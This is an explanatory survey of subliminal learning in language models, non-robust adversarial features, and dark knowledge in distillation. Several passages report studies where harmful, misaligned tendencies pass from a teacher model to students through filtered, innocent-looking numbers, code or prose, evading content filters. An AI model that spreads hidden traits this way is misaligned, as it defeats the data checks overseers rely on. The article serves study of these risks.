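# Learnable signals people cannot see: non-robust features, dark knowledge, dataset distillation and subliminal learning

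## What subliminal learning is and why it was surprising

Subliminal learning occurs when a student language model acquires a trait of a teacher model by training on teacher outputs whose meaning is unrelated to that trait. A trait is a measurable tendency, such as how often a model answers "owl" when asked for its favourite animal. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described the effect in a 2025 preprint, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. In their best-known experiment, the student trained on lists of numbers written by the teacher and then named owls far more often than before.

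Developers routinely train one model on another's outputs, a practice called distillation. They use it to build smaller or cheaper models and to produce synthetic training text. Chauhan and Shah (2026), in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, state the assumption behind it, that a model's outputs can transmit only what they explicitly contain. Under this assumption, an engineer who reads through a file of numbers and finds only numbers can safely train on it, but the owl experiment is a counterexample.

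Earlier machine learning research had already shown that models can learn things from training data that people cannot find in it. Models had learned from faint patterns in photographs, from the different probabilities a teacher model assigns to wrong answers, and from synthetic images computed for one particular network. How far those results anticipated subliminal learning depends on exactly what the owl experiment showed, which takes a few technical terms to explain.

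### How a model learns from another model's outputs

A language model treats text as a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, digits) and predicts the next one. For every token in its vocabulary it computes a raw score, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, in the form that *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* (2025) gives for next-token prediction:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

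Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$ and $T$ is the temperature. If three tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Raising the temperature to 2 flattens them to about 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. To write text, the model draws a token at random with these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats.

A training target can be a hard label, which gives probability 1 to the token that came next and 0 to all the others, or a soft label, which gives a probability for every option. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) compares distillation with each kind. With hard labels the student trains on the tokens the teacher generated, and with soft labels it trains on the teacher's next-token probabilities. A single "738" in the data shows that the teacher generated 738, but not that 739 was nearly as likely.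 Over thousands of sequences, though, the generated tokens give a rough estimate of the teacher's probabilities.

Learning itself means changing the network's weights, the adjustable numbers (often billions of them) that determine its logits. A loss function measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the target. Gradient descent works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers it:

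$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \nabla L(w)$$

where $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss and $\eta$ for the step size. With softmax and the usual loss, the slope with respect to each logit is simply the model's probability minus the target probability. A hard label therefore pushes one logit up and all the others down, while a soft label pulls every probability towards a value of its own. Most of the weights serve every token at once, however. A step that makes "738" likelier after a certain list of numbers can also shift, very slightly, what the model answers to a question about animals.

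Gradient descent starts from random weights when it trains a new network. In fine-tuning, which is further training of a model that already works, it starts from the weights of an existing base model. Two networks with the same design but different starting weights can end up behaving alike even though their weights are unrelated, so the same training example can change them in quite different ways.

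### The owl experiment, step by step

The researchers begin with a base model and give it a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes every conversation. The prompt tells the model that it loves owls, thinks about them all the time and should let that love colour its answers. This is the teacher. (Fine-tuning a model to have the preference also works.)

Next they ask the teacher for something unrelated. A typical request, from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), is to continue the sequence 378, 232, 489, 550 with more three-digit random numbers, separated by commas. A filter then removes every reply that breaks the format or contains anything besides numbers and separators. For *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (September 2026), van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría collected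 30,000 replies from each teacher and kept 10,000 after filtering.

The student is a fresh copy of the same base model, without the owl prompt. The researchers fine-tune it on the surviving requests and replies, so it only practises continuing number lists as the teacher did. They then ask it 50 questions such as "Name your favorite animal using only one word", each many times, and the score is the share of answers that name the owl. A control student is trained the same way on numbers from the model without the owl prompt. Fine-tuning on any narrow data can disturb a model's answers, so the researchers use the control to measure how much of the change is due to that alone.

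*You Didn't Have to Say it Like that* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that in the original experiment, students of the owl teacher chose owls 48 percentage points more often than the baseline.

That figure comes from one of the more favourable cases. Cloud and colleagues saw the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. Nief and colleagues recount that, in the open model Qwen2.5-7B, Cloud and colleagues saw it only for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. By changing the size of the LoRA adapter (a small trainable correction added to frozen weights), Nief and colleagues also obtained it for eagles, owls and wolves, but not for dolphins. In their tests, the effect also largely disappeared when the student's system prompt at evaluation differed from the one used in fine-tuning.

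Van der Weijden and colleagues also found that the effect varied by trait and model. One Qwen student named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, against 0.06% for the control. Yet Qwen students of the elephant, dog and tiger teachers named those animals less often than the control did, and a third model, Ministral-8B, showed almost no effect for any trait. Other groups can reproduce subliminal learning, but it can't be expected for an arbitrary trait and model.

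### Other data, other traits, and the shared base model

Cloud and colleagues found that traits can also pass through computer code and chain-of-thought traces, the working a model writes out on the way to an answer. Harmful traits can pass this way too. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, summarise the finding that students inherited misalignment, a tendency to give harmful or malicious answers, from a misaligned teacher's numbers, code or reasoning. Besides filtering the number data for format, Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with known bad associations, such as 666 and 911, according to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

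Askin and colleagues measured how much misalignment passes from teacher to student when the training data are ordinary prose. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B teachers on bad medical or sports answers until, on average, 83.3% of the teachers' test answers were coherent but harmful. The teachers then answered a broad set of benign questions, and a second model screened out any harmful replies. Students trained on the remaining text gave harmful answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the base model. Training on the teacher's full next-token probabilities raised the figure to 71.5%. The choice of innocent-looking data also made a large difference. When mathematics problems replaced the benign questions, the student trained on text alone gave harmful answers only 25.6% of the time.

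*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), which shares three authors with the original paper, reports that in the original work the owl preference passed from teacher to student when both came from the same base model. It did not pass when the bases differed, as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Cloud and colleagues supported this with a theorem and a small digit-recognition network, but later groups, including Tang and colleagues, have found exceptions. For the typical case, Scientific American compares a network to pushpins on a board, joined by strings. If the teacher's and student's boards start out strung almost alike, pulling one string in the student towards its position in the teacher makes other parts of the student follow.

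In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) say the central mystery of subliminal learning is how data without semantic content can carry a semantic trait. They find it equally puzzling that the effect requires a shared model.

### Five claims inside one surprise

"A model learned to like owls from numbers" contains several claims. They are worth separating because an older result may support one of them but provide no evidence about the others.

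*Models can learn things from data that people cannot see in it.* The owl teacher's output looks like arbitrary numbers to a person. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a basic classifier to tell a trait teacher's sequences from control sequences, and it scored 0.53, barely above the 0.50 expected from guessing. Cloud told Scientific American that even the model that generated the numbers cannot match them to traits better than chance.

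The numbers still contain information about the animal named in the system prompt that generated them. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the system prompt that would make the numbers most probable. They proved that, given enough data and under mild conditions, this is the prompt that generated them. Their search produced a prompt naming the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The signal is therefore "invisible" only in the sense that readers and crude tests miss it, but a search like this one can detect it.

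*The topic of the data need not match what the student learns.* The experiment with owls and numbers arguably tests this claim only weakly, because numbers have little subject matter of their own. In a stronger test, Gisler and colleagues prompted a teacher to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences that insult them. The student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 percentage points over a control student, almost as much as the 19.1 points from paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals. Repeated mention of dolphins cannot explain this, because the control student trained on neutral paraphrases of the same insults and its preference barely moved from the untrained model's. Only two of the five animals in the study showed strong transfer, but for those two the opinion stated in the text made almost no difference.

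*Filtering by meaning does not remove the signal.* This is a stronger claim than that people cannot see the signal, since a filter can be much stricter than a casual reader. Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy told Scientific American she suspected that the original filtering had let through material related to the traits. That seems unlikely to fully explain the results with number lists, because a three-digit number can hold so little meaning, but the concern is reasonable for prose. Gisler and colleagues had one model discard every paraphrase that strayed from the original sentence and a second model recheck the rest. The second model rejected about 2% or fewer. Leakage on that scale is unlikely to explain a shift of 18 points, though no person checked the paraphrases.

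*The signal depends on the student's starting weights.* The trait did not transfer from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. This counts against the idea that the owl teacher simply favoured numbers people connect with owls, since any competent model could pick up that association, whatever its weights. It also makes the effect stranger than a hidden message, because whether a dataset carries the trait depends on the student as well as the data.

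*The student acquires a disposition, not only a skill.* Distillation is meant to transfer skills, so it seems new for a student to pick up a preference. Of the five claims, this one needs the most qualification. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, trained students on numbers from a teacher prompted to hate cats. Those students named a cat as an animal they love in 39% of answers, close to the 42% for students of a cat-loving teacher and far above the original model's 8%. The students seem to have picked up the topic of cats but not the teacher's attitude towards them. With the colour crimson, the attitude does seem to have carried over. Students of a teacher that loved crimson named it as their favourite in 65% of answers, compared with 3% for students of a teacher that hated it.

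The student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that a teacher with a preference for emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" by a larger factor than its probability of answering "emerald". In 678 of their 900 comparisons, another trait gained more than the teacher's own.

Skills can also be transmitted this way. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a teacher to count letters and trained a student on its answers to unrelated instructions. The student's counting accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a control student stayed at 26.6%. They also tested a skill that no model could have had beforehand, predicting the outputs of a small random network. A student with access to the teacher's probabilities learned part of this skill, explaining 38% of the variance in the outputs,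 compared with the teacher's 92%. A student with only the sampled tokens learned only the answer format. Hard labels like these can therefore transmit a preference or improve a skill the student already partly has, but in this test they did not transmit an arbitrary new skill.

### Three questions for earlier results

We can compare older findings with this one by asking three questions. The first is whether the signal is in the inputs, the labels, or the choice of tokens. In image classification, the picture and its label are separate, and either can carry a signal that a person would miss. In the owl experiment, the requests come from the same templates for the owl teacher and the control, so they carry no information about owls. The signal is in which numbers the teacher generated. In training, these numbers serve as both inputs and labels, since each token is the target of one prediction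 and part of the input to the next.

An experimenter can test whether a signal depends on a model's starting weights by training a network with different starting weights on the same data. If the second network learns the same thing, the data contain a pattern that exists independently of any one model. If it learns nothing, the data act more like a set of adjustments to one particular model, as was mostly the case in the original owl result.

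In subliminal learning, a model learns something unrelated to the task in its training data. For example, a model trained to continue lists of numbers then names owls as its favourite animal. This differs from a network that learns to recognise cats from unrecognisable pictures labelled "cat", where the pictures are odd training data but the network still learns the task the labels describe.

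## Non-robust features: predictive patterns in images that people do not see

An image classifier can label a photograph correctly and then confidently mislabel it after someone changes its pixels by amounts too small to notice. Researchers call the altered photograph an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation. The perturbation often transfers, meaning it also fools a second network with a different design and separate training.

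Before 2019, most explanations treated adversarial examples as defects. Networks might have overfitted to accidents of their training images, or every image might lie close to a boundary between classes because the space of images has thousands of dimensions. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attributed adversarial examples partly to the data. They proposed that photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label, and that networks learn these patterns just as they learn ears and tails. An adversarial perturbation would then change the patterns without changing the ears and tails. If so, a network should be able to learn to recognise cats from the faint patterns alone, even when no training picture labelled "cat" shows a cat.

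### Useful features and robust features

In their definitions, a feature is any function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns a number, such as a score for how furry the animal is. The definitions assume two classes, with a label $y$ of +1 or −1, and rescale every feature to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho$ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\right] \ge \rho$$

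where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over images and labels from the data. The product is positive whenever the feature and the label have the same sign, so a useful feature points to the right class on average. The feature is also $\gamma$-robustly useful, for some $\gamma$ above zero, if

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\,\right] \ge \gamma$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of perturbations an attacker may use, typically all changes up to a fixed size, and the infimum gives the value under the most damaging perturbation for each image. A useful, non-robust feature satisfies the first inequality for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \ge 0$. It predicts the label in ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class on average.

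A made-up example shows how a feature can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose each image has a background of 10,000 grey pixels. In class +1, every background pixel is brighter than mid-grey by 0.005, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In class −1, every background pixel is darker by the same amount. Each pixel also has independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, twenty times the signal, so a guess from one pixel is right only about 52% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 pixels leaves the signal at 0.005 but cuts the noise to 0.001. Guessing the class from whether the average is above or below mid-grey is then wrong less than once in a million images. The average's difference from mid-grey, rescaled to variance 1, has a usefulness of 0.98.

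If an attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.01, darkening the whole background of a +1 image by that amount moves its average from about +0.005 to −0.005. Brightening the background of a −1 image likewise flips the sign of its average, and the feature's worst-case score becomes −0.98. A person would not notice the change, because it is a tenth of the noise in each pixel.

Suppose the image also has a large square in the foreground, 0.3 brighter or darker than mid-grey, whose shade matches the class in 90% of images. The square's usefulness is 0.80, and the same attack lowers it only to 0.77. The square is therefore a robust feature, although the background predicts the class better.

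Ordinary training has no reason to prefer the square. In this framework a classifier adds up its features, each with a weight, and answers with the sign of the total:

$$C(x) = \operatorname{sgn}\Big(b + \sum_{f} w_f \, f(x)\Big)$$

Training adjusts the weights $w_f$ and the constant $b$ to predict labels, and the loss does not depend on whether a person could see the pattern.

Ilyas and colleagues worked this out exactly for two classes of normally distributed points. The most accurate classifier weights each direction by its signal divided by the variance of its noise. A direction with a signal of 1 and a variance of 1 gets a weight of 1, while a direction with a signal of 0.1 and a variance of 0.001 gets a weight of 100. The second direction contributes ten times as much to the total, and a change of 0.2 along it reverses that contribution. Ilyas and colleagues also proved that, for a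 fixed total amount of noise, the classifier is least vulnerable when the noise is equal in every direction.

Engineers can discourage non-robust features through adversarial training, in which the network trains on the most damaging perturbed version of each image. Ilyas and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy under attack rose from 0% to 70.9%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell from 95.3% to 90.8%. That fall is consistent with the network no longer using some helpful patterns.

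### Training on pictures that all look mislabelled

The main experiment starts with a standard network $C$ that has already learned CIFAR-10. For each training image $x$ the researchers pick a target class $t$. They then search for the small change that makes the network most inclined to answer $t$:

$$x_{adv} = \underset{\|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon}{\arg\min}\; L_C(x', t)$$

$L_C$ is the network's loss, and $\varepsilon$ limits the size of the change. The search method, projected gradient descent, takes downhill steps as training does, but it changes the pixels instead of the weights. If a step takes the image past the limit, the method moves it back within the limit.

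Ilyas and colleagues took 100 steps with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, measuring the size of a change as the square root of the summed squared changes to the colour values. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, a change of this size would shift each value by about 0.009, or a little over two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file.

The researchers then replace the original label with the target, so a picture that still plainly shows a bird may now be labeled "cat". They treat the whole training set this way, train a new network on it, and test that network on clean photographs with correct labels.

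They chose the targets in two ways. In the random set, each image gets a target drawn at random, so what a person sees in the picture is almost unrelated to its label. In the deterministic set, each image gets the class after its own in a fixed order, so every bird is labeled "cat" and every cat is labeled "deer".

The deterministic set is the stricter test because its visible content is misleading. A network could fit these labels by learning what birds look like and labeling them cats. On the clean test it would label real birds as cats and get almost everything wrong. It can score well only if it learned the faint cat pattern in the bird pictures and relies on that pattern more than on the visible bird.

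The researchers repeated the experiment on a restricted version of ImageNet, with larger photographs in nine groups such as dogs, birds and fish. The new networks had these accuracies on clean test images:

| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed images, deterministic targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

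Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10 and about 11% on the nine groups. Even the CIFAR-10 network trained on the deterministic set was right more than four times as often as guessing. When the researchers shifted the test labels in the same way as the training labels, so that "cat" counted as the right answer for a bird, the network scored only 16.2%, which means it had mostly learned the faint patterns rather than the visible shapes.

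The control used perturbations computed with an adversarially trained network, which relies much less on non-robust features. A new network trained on the resulting deterministic set scored 5.8% on the correct labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones. Because the perturbations contained no strong non-robust features, the new network learned to match the visible objects to the shifted labels, for example by calling birds cats. For a network to learn the correct labels from such a relabelled set, the perturbations therefore have to come from a network that uses non-robust features.

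The same idea could explain transfer. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a deterministic set that they had made with ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from this set were also the ones that, after ordinary training, were fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. One would expect this if the networks share non-robust features to different degrees.

### Robust features that leak in

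The online journal Distill published a set of responses to the paper in August 2019. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) doubted that the random set was free of robust features. A perturbation towards "cat" might add a trace of a robust feature, and a new network could learn from that trace. Goh took ten features from a linear classifier, chosen because they are simple enough for their robustness to be proved, and trained a linear model on the random set using only those features. The model classified 23.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly.

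The leak explains about a quarter of what the network learned beyond guessing on CIFAR-10. Guessing accounts for 10 points of both the leak's 23.5% accuracy and the network's 63.3%, which leaves 13.5 points out of 53.3. Goh describes the leak as at least 23.5 points of an accuracy of 88%, but 88% is the restricted-ImageNet result. The true share could be higher than a quarter, since a deeper model might find more leaked features.

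Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the point and explained how such a leak can occur. For example, suppose a robust feature equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can change it by 0.1. If the labels are random, the feature is uncorrelated with them at first. Moving the feature 0.1 towards the label in every image raises the average product of feature and label from 0 to 0.1. That small correlation has the right sign, so a learner that follows it will classify clean cats and dogs correctly.

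Deterministic relabelling labels every dog "cat" and every cat "dog", so the average product starts at −1 and the attack raises it only to −0.9. A model that learns from this feature will therefore misclassify clean images. Consistent with this, the robust features in Goh's test gave an accuracy of 6.81% on the deterministic set, which is below chance. This makes the 43.7% accuracy much better evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3%, although it is lower.

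### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain no such features. An ordinary attack that turns a dog into a plane may make the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky, and that is a real clue about planes. To avoid such clues, Nakkiran trained ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. The attack then had to fool the original network $f$ while the other networks $f_i$ continued to give the true class $y$:

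$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\left[L(f_i, x, y)\right]$$

These perturbations still fooled the original network in 98.6% of cases, but a newly trained network in only 0.8%, compared with 52.1% for ordinary perturbations. A new network trained on a deterministic set made with them learned nothing from them about real images. It classified 2.5% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 23.7% when the perturbations were ordinary. It scored 75.9% on the shifted labels, so it had learned the visible shapes rather than the perturbations.

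Nakkiran also built a case in which the vulnerability comes entirely from training. Each image is all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the images have the wrong label. A simple rule separates the two classes even when an attacker can change every pixel by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. But a network trained on 10,000 of these images until it memorised the wrong labels changed its prediction for almost every test image when an attacker could change the pixels by only 0.01. A network that stopped training before it memorised the wrong labels was robust.

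Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also took Nakkiran's result as support, because the perturbations that didn't transfer also didn't teach models useful features. Their inference seems logically sound to me, but Nakkiran's numbers weaken one part of their case.

They had pointed to the scores of 43.7% and 16.2% as a sign that networks rely more on the faint patterns than on the visible ones. In Nakkiran's replication with ordinary perturbations, limited to 8 of 255 brightness steps per colour value, the new network scored 23.7% on the correct labels and 40.4% on the shifted ones, so it relied more on the visible shapes. When the limit applied to the total change instead, the network relied slightly more on the faint patterns, scoring 33.2% on the correct labels and 27.3% on the shifted ones. Networks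 can learn non-robust features when visible ones are also predictive, but which kind they rely on more depends on the set-up.

Nakkiran also called the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, it is possible to construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all real images and differs only on slightly altered versions of them, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. Engstrom and colleagues conceded that their definition admits such artificial combinations of a useful robust feature and a useless non-robust one, but argued that they could not explain the result of the deterministic experiment. A perturbation would flip only the useless part. The useful part would stay unchanged and be paired with the wrong label, so the new network would fail the clean test. The experiment is therefore better evidence for useful non-robust features than the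 definition alone would suggest.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, replicated both sets of results and proposed a way to distinguish the two kinds of adversarial example. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights and compare the copies' average output before and after the perturbation. If the output changes about as much as it does between real images of the two classes, the perturbation has altered features of the data. If it hardly changes, the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

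A sizeable share of small perturbations were bugs, while most larger ones used non-robust features. Bugs also rarely survived changes to the image. After random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes, ordinary adversarial examples kept their target label 95.1% of the time. Those built not to transfer kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually predicted the true class again.

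### Useful for labels, but not for much else

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether non-robust features help with anything besides predicting labels. They built images that look like noise to people but preserve a standard classifier's internal representation of the original images. They then trained networks on these images with three self-supervised methods, which use no labels: filling in hidden patches, matching altered copies of the same picture, and removing added noise. To score each network, they trained a simple classifier on its internal representation and divided the accuracy by what the same method achieves with the original images.

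On CIFAR-10, the non-robust images scored 0.914 when models were trained with labels, but only 0.307 when they were trained to fill in hidden patches, 0.433 when trained to match copies of the same image and 0.512 when trained to remove noise. Images built from robust features scored between 0.791 and 0.896 across all four methods. Similarly, attacks transferred well between models of different designs trained with labels, but poorly between models trained by different methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training.

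This narrows the original claim without refuting it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and by that measure the features remain useful. But a pattern that separates cats from dogs need not help a network fill in a missing patch of an image, and a network that trains differently may not learn it.

Li and colleagues also cast doubt on the reverse experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues tried to keep only robust features in the training images. Networks trained in the ordinary way on those images had reached 21.9% accuracy under attack, compared with 0% for networks trained the same way on the original images. Li and colleagues used a stronger set of attacks on their own version of the experiment and measured 3.65%. Crawford and colleagues also found that such images still contain non-robust features, so removing these features from the data has proved harder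 than showing that a network can learn from them.

### Where the patterns come from

Some non-robust features may be related to things people can recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes faint patterns that are only artefacts of a dataset from faint patterns entangled with robust features. An entangled pattern looks meaningless by itself but tends to occur with something a person would recognise. A perturbation that adds only the faint pattern therefore looks like noise.

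More recent work looks for the cause inside the network. A layer often has to represent more features than it has dimensions. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the example of ResNet-18, which computes scores for 1,000 classes from 512 numbers. The network can manage this by giving each feature a direction that overlaps slightly with others, an arrangement called superposition. The cost is interference. If feature $i$ has direction $\mathbf{v}_i$ and strength $a_i$, the layer's reading for feature $j$ is

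$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i \,(\mathbf{v}_j \cdot \mathbf{v}_i)$$

In ordinary images few features are active at once, so their overlaps add little to the reading for any other feature. An attacker can raise many features together. If 50 unrelated features each overlap with "cat" by 0.1, raising each by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the reading for "cat", even though nothing cat-like in the image has changed.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in small networks that represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a full-sized image classifier, they could test only the second effect, using an indirect measure, and the result was consistent. Stevinson and colleagues used the overlaps between features in small networks to calculate the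 best possible attack, and real attacks nearly matched it. The share of attacks that transferred between networks rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' feature arrangements became more alike. Stevinson and colleagues consider superposition sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and present it as a complement to the account based on data.

Superposition explains well why unrelated patterns can change a class score, and why networks that learned from similar data have similar weak points. It explains the results with mislabelled pictures less well. If a perturbation raised the "cat" score only through interference in one network, a new network trained on the perturbed pictures would learn a pattern that real cats don't have, and would fail on clean photographs. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain mixtures of features that are themselves useful, which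 would explain the results, but they did not test this.

### Race in X-rays

An attack created the faint patterns in these experiments, but a medical study found that unaltered images also contain a signal people miss. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained networks to predict whether patients described themselves as Asian, Black or White. Radiologists generally believe that they cannot tell this from an X-ray.

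The study measured success by AUC, the probability that a model scores a random member of a group higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On chest X-rays from hospitals that supplied no training images, the networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99.

The researchers then tested simpler explanations. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and disease labels gave at most 0.61. Age, sex, disease and body build together reached about 0.65. Performance stayed high after the researchers removed the brightest pixels, which show bone, and in most cases a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. It also stayed high after a filter removed so much of the broad structure that the radiologists on the team could not tell the picture was an X-ray. However, the AUC was only 0.75 for a model trained on data with equal rates of disease across groups, so disease may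 contribute. Balancing a dataset usually means discarding images, though, which can lower performance by itself.

Results for other kinds of medical data are mixed. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart, including at other institutions. Their predictions of race were less accurate, generalized poorly, and appeared to rely on other characteristics that differ between the groups in the data. But *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) found that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone. Since race is a social category, models must be predicting it from something correlated with it, and Gichoya and colleagues could not identify what that is in chest X-rays.

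Experts cannot see the X-ray signal, but this does not show that it is non-robust in the technical sense, because Gichoya and colleagues tested blur, noise and low resolution, not adversarial perturbations. Blur weakened the signal, reducing the AUC to between 0.64 and 0.72, but did not remove it. People can miss a pattern because it is fragile and faint, or because they have never learned to look for it.

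### How this compares with the owl experiment

In the mislabelled pictures, the signal is in the pixels. The new network learns to associate the pattern added by the perturbation with the label "cat". Without the perturbation, it would learn only the wrong name for each class from the deterministic labels. The signal in the owl experiment is instead in the teacher's choice of numbers.

Networks with different starting weights, and even different designs, can learn the image signal. When Eric Wallace proposed that the new network was a distilled copy of the old one, Engstrom and colleagues replied that a network of another design cannot be copying the old one's weights. The owl preference, by contrast, did not pass from GPT-4.1 to Qwen. Nakkiran's perturbations are closer to the owl preference, since they work on one trained network and hardly at all on others. But Nakkiran used them to train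 only new networks, so the experiment did not test whether a network with the original's starting weights would have learned something from them.

The signal in the images also relates to the labelled task. A network trained on pictures of birds labelled "cat" gets better at recognising cats because those pictures contain patterns also found in real cat photographs. The owl teacher's student instead acquires a habit unrelated to its training task.

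## Dark knowledge: what a teacher's probabilities reveal beyond the right answer

The signal in the mislabelled bird pictures was in the pixels, but a signal can also be in the labels, with the pictures unchanged. A trained classifier gives every class a probability, and its probabilities for the wrong classes can differ by large factors even when all of them are close to zero. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, give the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier is very unlikely to mistake it for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. In *Dark knowledge*, the slides of a talk on the same work, they use the term "dark knowledge" for what such probabilities reveal about the function a teacher has learned.

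The most accurate classifier is often a very large network or an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks. Both take a lot of computation to run for many users. In 2006, Rich Caruana and collaborators showed that a single small model could learn from an ensemble's outputs. Hinton and colleagues generalised the method to address this problem and called it distillation. The student trains on the teacher's probabilities as soft labels, usually with a smaller second term in the loss for the correct hard labels.

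### What temperature does

A confident teacher's probabilities for wrong answers are too small to affect training much. Suppose a teacher looks at a handwritten 2 and has to choose between 2, 3 and 7. This particular 2 looks a little like a 3 and not at all like a 7, so the logits are 9, −1 and −8. Softmax turns these into very different probabilities at temperatures 1 and 20:

| | "2" | "3" | "7" |
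|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 9 | −1 | −8 |
| Probability at temperature 1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00000004 |
| Probability at temperature 20 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.21 |

At temperature 1, "3" is about a thousand times more likely than "7", but both probabilities are practically zero. At temperature 20, the difference is easy to see. For another image of a 2, with a long straight stroke, the logit for "7" might be higher than the logit for "3". The hard label would be "2" for both images.

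The effect on learning follows from the slope of the loss. If the student has logits $z_i$ and probabilities $q_i$, and the teacher has logits $v_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the slope for each student logit is $(q_i - p_i)/T$. This is again the student's probability minus the target, now divided by the temperature $T$.

An untrained student gives each of the three digits a probability of one third. At temperature 1, $q_i - p_i$ is about 0.333 for both "3" and "7", so the first training step lowers both logits equally, just as a hard label would. At temperature 20, the differences are 0.035 for "3" and 0.123 for "7", so the step lowers the logit for "7" three and a half times as much as the logit for "3".

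At very high temperatures the formula becomes simpler. When $T$ is much larger than the logits, every exponent is close to zero, and $e^x$ is then roughly $1 + x$. Adding the same constant to all logits leaves softmax unchanged, so we can also shift each set of logits to add up to zero. With $N$ classes, the denominator of each softmax is then close to $N$, so the student's probability $q_i$ is roughly $(1 + z_i/T)/N$ and the teacher's probability $p_i$ is roughly $(1 + v_i/T)/N$. Subtracting the second from the first and dividing by $T$ gives a slope of about

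$$\frac{z_i - v_i}{N T^2}$$

The slope is proportional to the difference between the student's logit and the teacher's. In the example, at temperature 100, the approximate values of $q_i - p_i$ are −0.030, 0.003 and 0.027, and the exact values are −0.031, 0.004 and 0.026. Minimising the squared difference between logits, as Caruana's group had done, gives a slope of the same form, so their method is distillation in the limit of high temperature. Because of the factor $1/T^2$, the slopes also shrink quickly as the temperature rises, so Hinton and colleagues multiply the soft-label loss by $T^2$ when they combine it with the hard-label loss.

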